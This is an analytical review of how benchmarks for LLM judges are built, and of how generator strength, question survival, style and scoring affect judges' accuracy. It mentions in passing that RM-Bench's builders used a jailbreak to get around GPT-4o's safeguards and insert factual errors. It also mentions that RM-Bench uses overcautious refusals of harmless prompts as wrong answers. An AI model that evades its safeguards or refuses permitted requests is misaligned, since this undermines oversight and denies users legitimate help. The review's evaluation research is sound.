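But GPT-4.1-mini did the counting, and it may have the same weakness as the verifiers. If strong generators' contradictions are harder for models to notice, it will miss more of them, and part of the decline will be an undercount. The count also shows only that strong generators make fewer surface errors and have lower TNRs. A more direct test would check whether verifiers reject a single generator's wrong responses more often when those responses contain surface errors.

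*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) avoids the counting problem by using a program to find the errors. Models wrote proofs in a formal language new to them. Weaker models made mostly syntactic errors, which break the rules of the language, while the strongest made mostly semantic ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged about 33 errors per proof, the vast majority syntactic. This fits the proposed shift from visible errors to deeper ones, although syntax errors in an unfamiliar language are only roughly comparable to careless mistakes in ordinary prose.

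Missing cases also seem to be harder to notice than contradictions. When *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on reasoning that contained planted omissions, contradictions or fabrications, both groups found omissions the hardest to detect. Unlike a contradiction, an omission gives the reader no specific sentence to object to. Llama-3.1-8B's mistake about the primes was a contradiction and GPT-4o's was an omission, so the result matches Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts. Natural omissions may differ from planted ones, however.

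*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways that verifiers come to accept flawed olympiad proofs. In the first, the verifier repeats the flawed argument and approves it, much as Qwen2.5-72B did. In the second, it fills a gap in the proof with its own argument and gives the proof credit for it. A verifier that makes the second mistake may be good at math, since it can supply the missing argument.

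Verifiers can often catch these errors when prompted differently. Naik and colleagues used 140 flawed proofs to develop 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. One prompt, for example, asked it to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. For all but a few of the proofs, the model found the right error with at least one prompt. No single prompt worked for nearly as many proofs, and with the strictest one the model found the error in 108.

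Verification may still be hard even with many prompts. The researchers tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and some prompts rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. Rejecting every proof that failed any of the 12 prompts would be far too strict. When the researchers instead combined prompts by a vote and tuned them for balanced accuracy, Qwen3.5-35B improved from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset. A low TNR on strong generators' errors therefore depends partly on how the verifier is prompted.

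Research on newer models complicates the account of which errors are hard. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared failed university-level proofs by GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with those by the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B:

| Main error in the failed proof | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, such as misreading the problem or proving the wrong thing | 41 | 48 |
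| Unsupported assumption or misapplied theorem | 12 | 17 |
| Reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a miscalculation | 26 | 81 |
| Structure, such as an unfinished argument | 2 | 18 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | **94** | **177** |

As a generator, GPT-5.5 made far fewer reasoning and structural errors, but almost as many strategic ones. When it acted as a verifier on a separate set of expert-graded proofs, reasoning and structural errors accounted for 88% of the flawed proofs it accepted, and strategic errors for about 10%. Strategic errors should have dominated if verifiers mainly missed the errors typical of strong generators.

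These percentages depend on how common each type of error was in the set, so they don't show which types are hardest to detect. The categories are also too broad to separate visible mistakes from hidden ones, since a reasoning error can be an obvious miscalculation or a subtle leap in logic. Still, verifiers evidently also miss errors that aren't typical of strong models. Kong and colleagues also note that GPT-5.5 overlooked many errors of kinds it rarely made itself.

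### Frontier models' olympiad proofs

Zhou and colleagues labelled responses by final answer alone, and their strongest generators were much weaker than the best models of late 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger generators and had experts mark every step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The researchers kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all.

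Marking the solutions took more than 500 hours, and each mark went through three rounds of review. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly the weakest generator, with 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

The same three models then served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more often than those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the difficulty of catching errors did not follow generator strength exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

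Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that six models tested on medical images were similarly lenient toward their own wrong answers. But GPT-5 also had its lowest TNR on Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so self-leniency doesn't fully explain the result.

This comparison is less controlled than the one by Zhou and colleagues because Pandit and colleagues did not restrict it to problems that all three generators got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on almost all the problems, including the easier ones, while GPT-5's errors came from harder ones. Some of the difference in TNR may therefore come from the problems rather than the generators. The wrong steps are also not independent, because one early mistake can make every later step count as wrong, so a few long solutions can have a large effect on a generator's TNR.

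How hard these errors are to catch also depends heavily on the verifier. Across all three generators, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps and rejected 78.7% of wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of correct steps but rejected only 10.1% of wrong ones.

Verifiers also scored much lower on these proofs than on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions mostly come from weaker generators. In both tests, a verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on these proofs, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5.

 

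These drops can't be attributed entirely to the generators, because the questions changed too. Based on the subset sizes in *NCV* (2025), 1,400 of the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* (41%) are in the two easier subsets, which cover elementary word problems and competition math. Pandit and colleagues count 10.3% of *ProcessBench* as open-ended, compared with 78.5% of their own benchmark.

The scoring method also magnifies the drops. Both benchmarks report the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which is close to zero whenever either rate is. On the olympiad proofs, Llama-3.3-70B had a TPR of 97.6% and a TNR of 1.3% in this task, which gives a harmonic mean of 2.5% but a balanced accuracy of 49.4%.

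### Coding agents and newer judges

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) provides the closest test with 2026 models. It covers attempts by 35 coding agents (systems that use a language model to fix software) to resolve real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Three judges, including GPT-6 Sol, decided whether each patch succeeded.

The three judges were more likely to accept a failed patch from a stronger agent, even among patches for the same issue. For each judge, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the share of its failed patches that the judge accepted was between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but acceptance of failed patches rose faster.

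The two trends have opposite effects on pairwise accuracy. The study measures their net effect by subtracting the false acceptance rate from the TPR. This difference equals TPR + TNR − 1, so it rises and falls with pairwise accuracy under the coin rule. Its average correlation with agent strength was −0.75, which implies that pairs from stronger agents would be harder for these judges overall.

The agents were public configurations of one scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and nobody varied their strength experimentally. The correlations could therefore be due to other differences between the agents, such as how they write their patches.

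Issue difficulty also had a large effect. The judges accepted failed patches 38 to 48 points less often on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none of them had. This agrees with the results for Zhou and colleagues' reasoning verifiers but not for their standard ones. With judges like these, comparing the agents' failures on different issues would make the stronger agents' errors look even harder to detect than they are.

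## Drawing both responses from one strong model

If strong generators make errors that judges miss, a benchmark builder can get hard pairs by taking both responses from one of them. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench this way in October 2024, using GPT-4o. The design also removes most differences in style, because the same model writes both the correct and the wrong answer.

### JudgeBench's pipeline

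The pipeline can turn any set of questions with checkable answers into response pairs. For JudgeBench, it ran as follows:

1. The researchers took questions from three existing benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplied logic puzzles and competition math, and LiveCodeBench supplied programming-contest problems.
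2. GPT-4o answered each question several times. For MMLU-Pro, it wrote 7,000 responses to 1,400 questions, or five per question.
3. A program graded the responses by comparing final answers with the key or by running unit tests.
4. GPT-4o-mini graded the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench responses again, ignoring their format. The researchers discarded any response on which the two grades differed.
5. They dropped every question that GPT-4o had always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly.
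6. For each remaining question, they paired one correct response with one wrong response.

The second grading matters because the program can mark a correct answer wrong. GPT-4o had to end each MMLU-Pro answer by writing its chosen letter five times, and the program searched for that string. On an anatomy question, GPT-4o correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", so the program marked it wrong. The two grades differed on 2.3% of the MMLU-Pro responses, or about 160. Suppose GPT-4o answers a question correctly five times but gets the format wrong once. The program records four correct answers and one error, so the question passes the filter and produces a pair with two correct answers. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions passed with the second grading in place, so 160 false errors could have spoiled a large share of the pairs.

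From those 347 questions, the researchers drew 11 per discipline. The full benchmark has 350 pairs:

| Category | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 |
| Math | LiveBench | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 |

The set is large enough for rough comparisons. A score near 57% has a standard error of about 2.6 points on the whole set, but about 7.6 points on the coding pairs. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set to 770 pairs, the scores of six judges moved by up to 4.3 points and their ranking stayed the same.

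In an example pair from Tan and colleagues, the question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The noise has a power of 1, and the channel's output, which combines signal and noise, has a power of 2. The capacity in bits is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Signal and noise are independent, so their powers add up to the output power. This makes S = 2 − 1 = 1 and the capacity ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The wrong response treats the output power as the signal power and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. Its formula and arithmetic are correct, so the misreading is its only error. Zhou and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake as typical of strong generators.

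The pipeline does not select for subtle mistakes. Any response that fails the check can become a negative, including one that contradicts itself, so the difficulty of the pairs depends on how subtle GPT-4o's errors on these questions are.

### The case against mixing generators

Tan and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from one strong model. They decided against pairing correct and wrong answers from different models because weaker models' errors may be too easy to spot, judges may rely on differences in style, and judges tend to favor their own writing.

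The worry about weak models is well founded, since Zhou and colleagues' verifiers rejected weak generators' errors much more often than strong generators' errors. But this is a reason to use strong generators, not to use only one. A benchmark could also avoid weak models by pairing GPT-4o's correct answers with wrong ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Tan and colleagues did not build a version of JudgeBench with the same questions but responses from different models, so their results don't show how much easier that version would have been. They ran five judges on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, with the same prompt and scoring. The best judge scored 64% on JudgeBench, lower than the top score on any of the others, but those benchmarks use different and mostly easier questions.

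A shared style does not make pairs hard if the error is visible. By 2024, the best judges had almost perfect scores on RewardBench's math and code pairs, even though its correct and buggy programs are nearly identical. Tan and colleagues suspect that reward models had trained on some of that data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the code pairs: a reader can see the bugs in the text. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probability without writing any reasoning, both scored 99–100% on the code pairs. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where a judge has to trace what the program does, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 21.4 points.

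There is better evidence that using one generator removes stylistic cues. JudgeBench's correct and wrong responses average 562 and 561 tokens. About half the pairs differ in length by more than roughly 15%, but Li and colleagues found that the correct response was longer in only 50% of those pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer response would do no better than chance on them.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to testing for cues in general. Its judge compares embeddings (numerical representations of text) and does no step-by-step reasoning. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench (95% interval 42.6% to 51.8%), no better than chance. Further tuning brought it to 76.4% on held-out examples of the tuning data but added only 6 points on JudgeBench. The judge had learned to use whatever cues its training data offered, but few of them were present in JudgeBench. A stricter test would train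 a classifier on JudgeBench-style responses with the questions hidden, as Zellers and colleagues did with BERT.

Reward models' scores also suggest that the coding pairs contain few usable cues. Four of the five models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on coding, and the fifth scored 54.8%. On math, the five scored between 64.3% and 83.9%. The math scores may reflect real mathematical ability, but wrong solutions could also differ from correct ones in some way other than length, such as sounding less certain.

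Pairs without style differences can't be used to test whether a judge would resist a misleading style, but a balanced mixture of two generators could. Suppose generators A and B each write the correct response in half the pairs, and the other writes the incorrect one. A judge that always prefers A's writing then scores 50%, no better than chance, and comparing its scores on the two halves would reveal the preference. This only works if A and B are about equally strong, because a much stronger model would rarely give a wrong answer to questions that the weaker one gets right.

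Using one generator also prevents self-preference from favoring either response in a pair. But it puts the generator at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pipeline keeps the questions that GPT-4o, the generator, answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell sharply when they reran the pipeline with it as the generator. Other models from the generator's family, such as GPT-4o-mini, may share some of this disadvantage, since Lu and colleagues found that verifiers are lenient toward wrong answers from their own family. Tan and colleagues' argument that the bias affects only the generator is therefore probably too optimistic.

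### Candidates from generators of similar size

RewardBench 2 draws its responses from many models. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) selected items from it whose four candidate responses all came from small models, all from medium ones or all from large ones. The small judges they tested, with up to 8 billion parameters, had trouble scoring above chance on these items. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling apart responses from similarly capable models.

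The result agrees with Tan and colleagues' reasoning but adds little support for it. On the full benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, the judges averaged between 17.3% and 21.0% with three standard ways of prompting for a verdict, partly because ties and badly formatted verdicts counted as wrong. Scores that start below chance can't drop much when the candidates become more alike. Selecting items by generator size also changes which questions are included, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in both strength and style.

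Wang and colleagues' own method did better, averaging 34.5% on the full benchmark, and it beat ordinary judging in all three size groups. The judge reads only the response and guesses the instruction behind it. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, which mainly detects whether a response is on topic. The method scored 59.6% on the subset with off-topic negatives, but 27.9% on factuality and 27.2% on math, barely above chance. Its lead in the similar-size groups may therefore come mostly from off-topic answers, which remain easy to reject even when equally capable models wrote all the candidates.

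In the same study, Wang and colleagues also had judges pick the best of 16 responses from a single model, which they call a harder setting because the responses are so alike. Some of the standard judging methods picked worse responses as the number of candidates grew. The study didn't include a comparison with 16 responses from different models, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a shared generator either.

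### Whether a judge must be able to answer the question

JudgeBench rests on a premise about the generator itself. If a model can't answer a question reliably, Tan and colleagues reason, it will also have trouble telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. To test the connection between the two abilities, they had four models solve the benchmark's questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges:

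| Model and task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, solving | 48.7 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o, judging | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving | 61.0 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, solving | 48.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 57.7 |
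| Llama 3.1 405B, judging | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, solving | 33.1 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |

(The original table evidently swaps Llama's solving scores for reasoning and math. It gives 67.86% for reasoning, which is 38 of 56, and 63.27% for math, which is 62 of 98, but there are 98 reasoning pairs and 56 math pairs.)

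For three of the four models, the overall scores on the two tasks are within about 2 points of each other. The four models also rank in the same order on both tasks, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But large differences between math and code cancel out in the overall scores. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher at judging math than at solving it, and 14 points lower at judging code than at writing it. All four models were better at judging math than at solving it, though Llama only slightly, and all four were better at writing code than at judging it.

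A program can fail because of one unhandled case, and a judge has to find that case by reading the code without running it. A solver only needs to write one program that works. In math, a judge can compare two solutions and look for the step where they differ, which may be easier than solving the problem from scratch. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the categories are small. GPT-4o's coding gap amounts to 6 pairs and its math gap to 9.

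The percentages for solving and judging are also not on the same scale. A random guess on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, while random verdicts would score 25% under JudgeBench's strict rule. Gemini scored only 26.2% on coding. Its judging score might have been much closer to its solving score if the benchmark had averaged the results from the two orders.

The match between the two scores is even less informative for GPT-4o, because the pipeline kept an MMLU-Pro question only if GPT-4o had given both correct and wrong answers to it, typically between one and four correct out of five. GPT-4o would therefore solve these questions roughly half the time on a new attempt, regardless of its ability as a judge. The other three models' scores are more informative because the questions weren't selected by their results.

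The judging prompt may also bring the scores closer together. The judge had to write its own answer before comparing the responses, which makes judging partly a solving task. With a plain prompt for only a verdict, GPT-4o's overall judging score dropped from 56.6% to 50.9%. Even then, it scored 66.1% on math, above its solving score of 58.9%.

The premise is about individual questions, so overall scores can't test it. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, so it could have done both on as few as 11% of the questions or as many as 55%. If the premise is right, the overlap should be large. Checking this would require comparing GPT-4o's judging accuracy on the questions it can solve with its accuracy on those it can't.

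Results from reward models give some reason to doubt that a judge must be able to solve a problem to judge responses to it. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as an ordinary judge. The strict scoring rule favors reward models, which exaggerates the difference. But 62.3% is still well above the 50% a reward model would get by chance, and an 8-billion-parameter model probably can't solve most of these problems. It may be able to detect signs of a wrong solution without being able to produce a right one.

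### JudgeBench scores since 2024

JudgeBench's initial scores suggested that judging such pairs was nearly impossible for most models. GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. Reasoning models did much better, and a 2025 revision of the paper reported 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

Extra reasoning helped o3-mini much more on reasoning and coding pairs than on knowledge pairs. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning and from 83.3% to 100% on coding, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge. Longer reasoning helps a judge trace a program or work through a logic puzzle, but it can't supply facts the judge doesn't know.

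By September 2026, the best judges made few errors. Li and colleagues report 93.1% on the same 350 pairs for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting. They scored each pair in only one order, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. But GPT-6's verdicts changed less than any other judge's when the order changed, so the strict rule probably wouldn't lower its score much. The pairs were hard for judges about as capable as GPT-4o, but most are not hard for models that can solve the problems easily.

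GPT-6's score of 93.1% means that it disagreed with 24 of the 350 labels, and some of those labels are probably wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the verdicts of 114 models to look for wrong benchmark labels. It flagged an item when stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the recorded answer. This method flagged 21 of the 241 JudgeBench pairs analyzed, including 14 of the 97 knowledge pairs. The paper also traces some benchmark errors to MMLU-Pro's answer key. JudgeBench's second grading couldn't catch these errors because GPT-4o-mini checked responses against the same key.

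A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since strong models could also agree on a wrong answer. In a review of the flagged items across all seven benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5.4 rated 81% as mislabelled or subjective.

### RM-Bench varies the style on purpose

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also argues against pairing responses from a strong model with those from a weak one, which earlier benchmarks did to save money. Like JudgeBench, it mostly uses GPT-4o for both responses, but it then rewrites them in different styles to measure how far style can mislead a reward model.

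The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four domains, and the wrong responses come from different places:

- For 529 math and 228 coding prompts, GPT-4o answered repeatedly, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect response. These are natural errors, as in JudgeBench.
- For 129 chat prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People checked that the errors were there.
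- For 157 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the wrong response is a refusal from GPT-4o under overcautious instructions.
- For 284 harmful prompts, the correct response is GPT-4o's refusal, and the wrong one is a harmful answer from an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

For about a fifth of the prompts, the two responses do not come from the same model. Some of the single-model pairs are also easy to tell apart, because one response is a refusal and the other is an answer. The best reward model on the benchmark scored 95.7% on safety but 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code.

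GPT-4o's original responses were detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o rewrote each one as detailed plain text and then as a short summary. Each prompt therefore has three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one, which make nine pairs. In three pairs, both responses have the same style ("normal"). In another three, the correct response has the more elaborate style ("easy"), and in the last three, the wrong response does ("hard").

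Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct explanation, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version with "entanglement" instead. It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same error, so the extra words raised the score more than the error lowered it. Under the standard formula, the correct response has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one, and the longer wrong response has a 54.5% chance of beating the correct one.

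The full results show how much style can matter when the underlying responses stay the same:

| Reward model | Easy: correct side more elaborate | Normal: same style | Hard: wrong side more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

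Skywork's score falls by 14 points when both responses have the same style, and by another 28 when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The first drop roughly indicates how much a benchmark can inflate scores when the stronger model writes every correct answer, though real models differ in more than length and formatting. SOLAR has the opposite preference and scores highest when the correct response is the plainer one. A benchmark that mixed generators would raise or lower these models' scores depending on which response had the more elaborate style.

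Newer judges are much harder to mislead with style. On a sample of 500 RM-Bench prompts, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6's accuracy fell from 91.8% when the two responses matched in style to 90.1% on the hard pairs, where the wrong response was more elaborate. JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, and a 2025 Skywork reward model scored 70.6% on the hard pairs.

The rewriting also makes the labels for chat pairs less reliable. In their audit, Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs as probable label errors, compared with 13% of the chat pairs whose responses match in style. An accurate summary of about 40 tokens may be a worse answer than a response of nearly 500 tokens with one factual error, so a judge that picks the longer response may be right even when the label counts it as wrong. The problem hardly affects math, where they flagged 3% of the hard pairs, because correctness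 determines which response is better.

In the chat pairs, the wrong responses are also longer on average than the correct ones. In the original Markdown style, responses with inserted errors average 489 tokens and correct ones average 423, while correct and wrong math solutions both average 720. Sampling the same model repeatedly kept the math solutions equal in average length, but asking it to insert errors made the chat responses longer, which further encourages judges that favor longer responses to choose the wrong one.

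Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench predicts how useful a reward model is in training. They examined four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the language models trained with them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the language models' results on math, coding and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores. They used RM-Bench's hard scores for math and safety but its normal scores for code, because they considered code less varied in style. With only four reward models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

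## Separating generator strength from question difficulty, style and scoring

JudgeBench and RM-Bench each take most of their pairs from one strong model, so we can't tell from their scores how a weaker or stronger generator would have changed the difficulty. Measuring this requires pairs from several generators. But changing the generator also changes which questions stay in the benchmark and how the responses look, and some scoring methods give a judge a higher score just because the generator is usually right. Readers can easily mistake any of these effects for a difference in the generators' errors.

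### Which questions survive

Builders drop any question whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and the builders draw k independent responses. All k are correct with probability p^k and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the question survives with probability

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, where the training recipe discards groups of responses that all pass or all fail. Survival is likeliest at p = 0.5 and becomes rare as the generator approaches perfection:

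| Chance that the generator is right (p) | 5 responses | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 95% | 23% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 5% | 8% | 47% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a question the generator solves 1% of the time is as unlikely to survive as one it solves 99% of the time.

A strong generator's loss of easy questions can lower a judge's score a great deal, whatever the errors look like. Take 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and a judge that picks the correct response in 90% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, no matter which model wrote them. With eight responses per question, two generators would give this judge very different scores:

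| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on easy questions | 50% | 99% |
| Pass rate on hard questions | 5% | 50% |
| Easy questions that survive | 99 | 8 |
| Hard questions that survive | 34 | 99 |
| Judge's pairwise accuracy | 84% | 67% |

The strong generator's pairs look 17 points harder, although its errors are exactly as easy to spot as the weak generator's. Drawing 64 responses per question would shrink the gap to about 5 points, because the strong generator would then fail at least once on nearly half of the easy questions.

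Selection can also leave a strong generator's set with many bad labels, because one misgraded response is enough to keep a question that the generator always solves. JudgeBench graded responses a second time to guard against this. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that random grading errors will make a group of eight correct responses look mixed 15% of the time if the grader misgrades 2% of responses, and 34% of the time if it misgrades 5%.

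These false survivors matter most when genuine ones are scarce. If a generator always solves 900 of 1,000 questions and solves each of the other 100 half the time, a grader that misreads 2% of responses would let through about 134 of the always-solved questions alongside 99 of the others. More than half of the benchmark would then be questions the generator never got wrong. A wrong answer key wouldn't cause this problem, because the grader would mark all eight correct responses wrong and the question would drop out.

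Reporting TPR and TNR separately helps distinguish the selection of harder questions from subtler errors in the responses. For the standard verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, harder questions mainly lowered TPR, while stronger generators mainly lowered TNR. If pairs from a new generator were harder only because the remaining questions were harder, most verifiers should reject more correct responses without accepting more wrong ones. This test is less clear for reasoning models, because harder questions also lowered their TNR.

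### CodeJudgeBench and the case for newer generators

CodeJudgeBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in July 2025, has pairs from several generators and reports judges' scores for each. Its 5,352 pairs come from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and they cover three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), models wrote programs for the problems. The judge has to pick the one that passes every unit test.
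- In code repair (2,409 pairs), models received a failed program and its error message and tried to fix it. The judge has to pick the fix that works.
- In test generation (840 pairs), models received a problem and an input and predicted the correct output. The judge sees one correct input–output pair and one incorrect one, with different inputs, and has to pick the correct one.

Claude-3.7-Sonnet, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro supplied responses for all three tasks, and four more models supplied them for code generation. Each judge had to write its own solution before comparing the two responses.

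Jiang and colleagues argue that the pairs in earlier benchmarks were easier because weaker generators such as GPT-4o produced them. As evidence, they report that every judge they compared scored much lower on their code-generation pairs than on those from earlier benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs but scored 82% on theirs.

That comparison changes the problems as well as the generator. A stronger generator always solves many of the LiveCodeBench problems that GPT-4o sometimes failed, so the benchmark loses those problems and gains others that GPT-4o never solved but the stronger generator sometimes does. Because the new set of problems is harder, a newer generator would produce a harder benchmark even if its bugs were no subtler than GPT-4o's.

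The comparison within CodeJudgeBench is better, because all the generators started from the same 1,055 problems. Twelve judges read each code-generation pair in up to three formats: the code alone, the code without its comments, and the whole response with any surrounding explanation. Their mean accuracy was as follows:

| Generator | Surviving problems | Code with comments | Code without comments | Whole response |
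|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 256 | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 430 | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 325 | 79.5% | 79.2% | Same as code with comments |

Claude usually responded with only code, so its full responses were not a separate condition. The generator's effect varied widely between judges, but the gap between Claude's pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro's averaged 17 points.

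Jiang and colleagues treat this variation as a weakness in the judges. They reason that whether code works is objective, so a judge should be equally accurate whichever model wrote it, and that the differences suggest style or formatting influences the verdicts. But some bugs are harder to find than others, even when the labels are objective, so a perfectly fair judge would still score lower on a generator whose bugs were subtler or whose surviving problems were harder.

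### Strength, problems or style

The natural reading of the table is that Gemini-2.5-Pro is the strongest of the three generators and therefore writes the subtlest bugs. The seven generators' code-generation pairs support this only in part. Jiang and colleagues classed each pair as easy, medium or hard according to how many of the best judges got it right, and the share of hard pairs depends heavily on the model family:

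| Generator | Code-generation pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 389 | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 430 | 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 256 | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 218 | 52% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 325 | 22% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 285 | 34% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 200 | 33% |

Within the Gemini family, larger models produced more hard pairs, and both Claude 4 models produced more than Claude 3.7, which fits the claim that stronger generators produce harder pairs. But Flash-Lite, the lightest of the Gemini models, produced a larger share of hard pairs than Claude-4-Opus, one of the strongest coding models of its time.

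If Claude were much weaker at these problems, that would explain why its pairs are easier. *CodeJudgeBench* doesn't report how many of the 1,055 problems each model solved, but other coding tests don't suggest a large gap. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), which covers 20 programming languages, Claude Opus 4 scored 52.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48.7%, both in reasoning mode. They tied at 40.3% in Python, and Gemini led by 3.4 points in C++. The order could well be different on contest problems, but it would take a large gap in strength to explain a 20-point difference in hard pairs.

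The number of surviving problems doesn't show how strong a generator is either. Gemini-2.5-Pro may have only 256 because it solved most of the others on all five attempts, but a model that often failed all five would also have few. So would a model of any strength that writes nearly the same program every time, because its attempts would pass or fail together.

Each generator's success rate on its surviving problems is more informative, but it doesn't separate generator strength from question difficulty. Claude was right four times out of five on 50% of its problems, while each Gemini model was right four times out of five on 62% of its own. Claude's lower rate could mean that its surviving problems were harder or that Claude was weaker, and these explanations have opposite implications for what made its pairs easy.

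Formatting explains little of the gap between Claude's pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Removing the comments widened the gap from 17.4 to 18.5 points, so judges were not finding Claude's bugs through its comments. Showing judges Gemini's explanations narrowed it to 14.1 points. But deleting comments leaves most of a model's style, including variable names, function length and choice of algorithm. Both programs in a pair come from the same model, so judges can't use this style to tell which one works, but it could make a bug easier or harder to see.

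Test generation provides a rough check, since a predicted output contains no code and hardly any style. On that task, 56% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs were hard, about the same as Gemini-2.5-Flash's 52%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's share was 73%. On programs, Claude's share of hard pairs was less than half of Flash's. So Claude's program pairs seem to have been easy because of something about the programs, such as their readability or the kinds of bugs in them. But the surviving problems also differ between the tasks, which weakens this inference.

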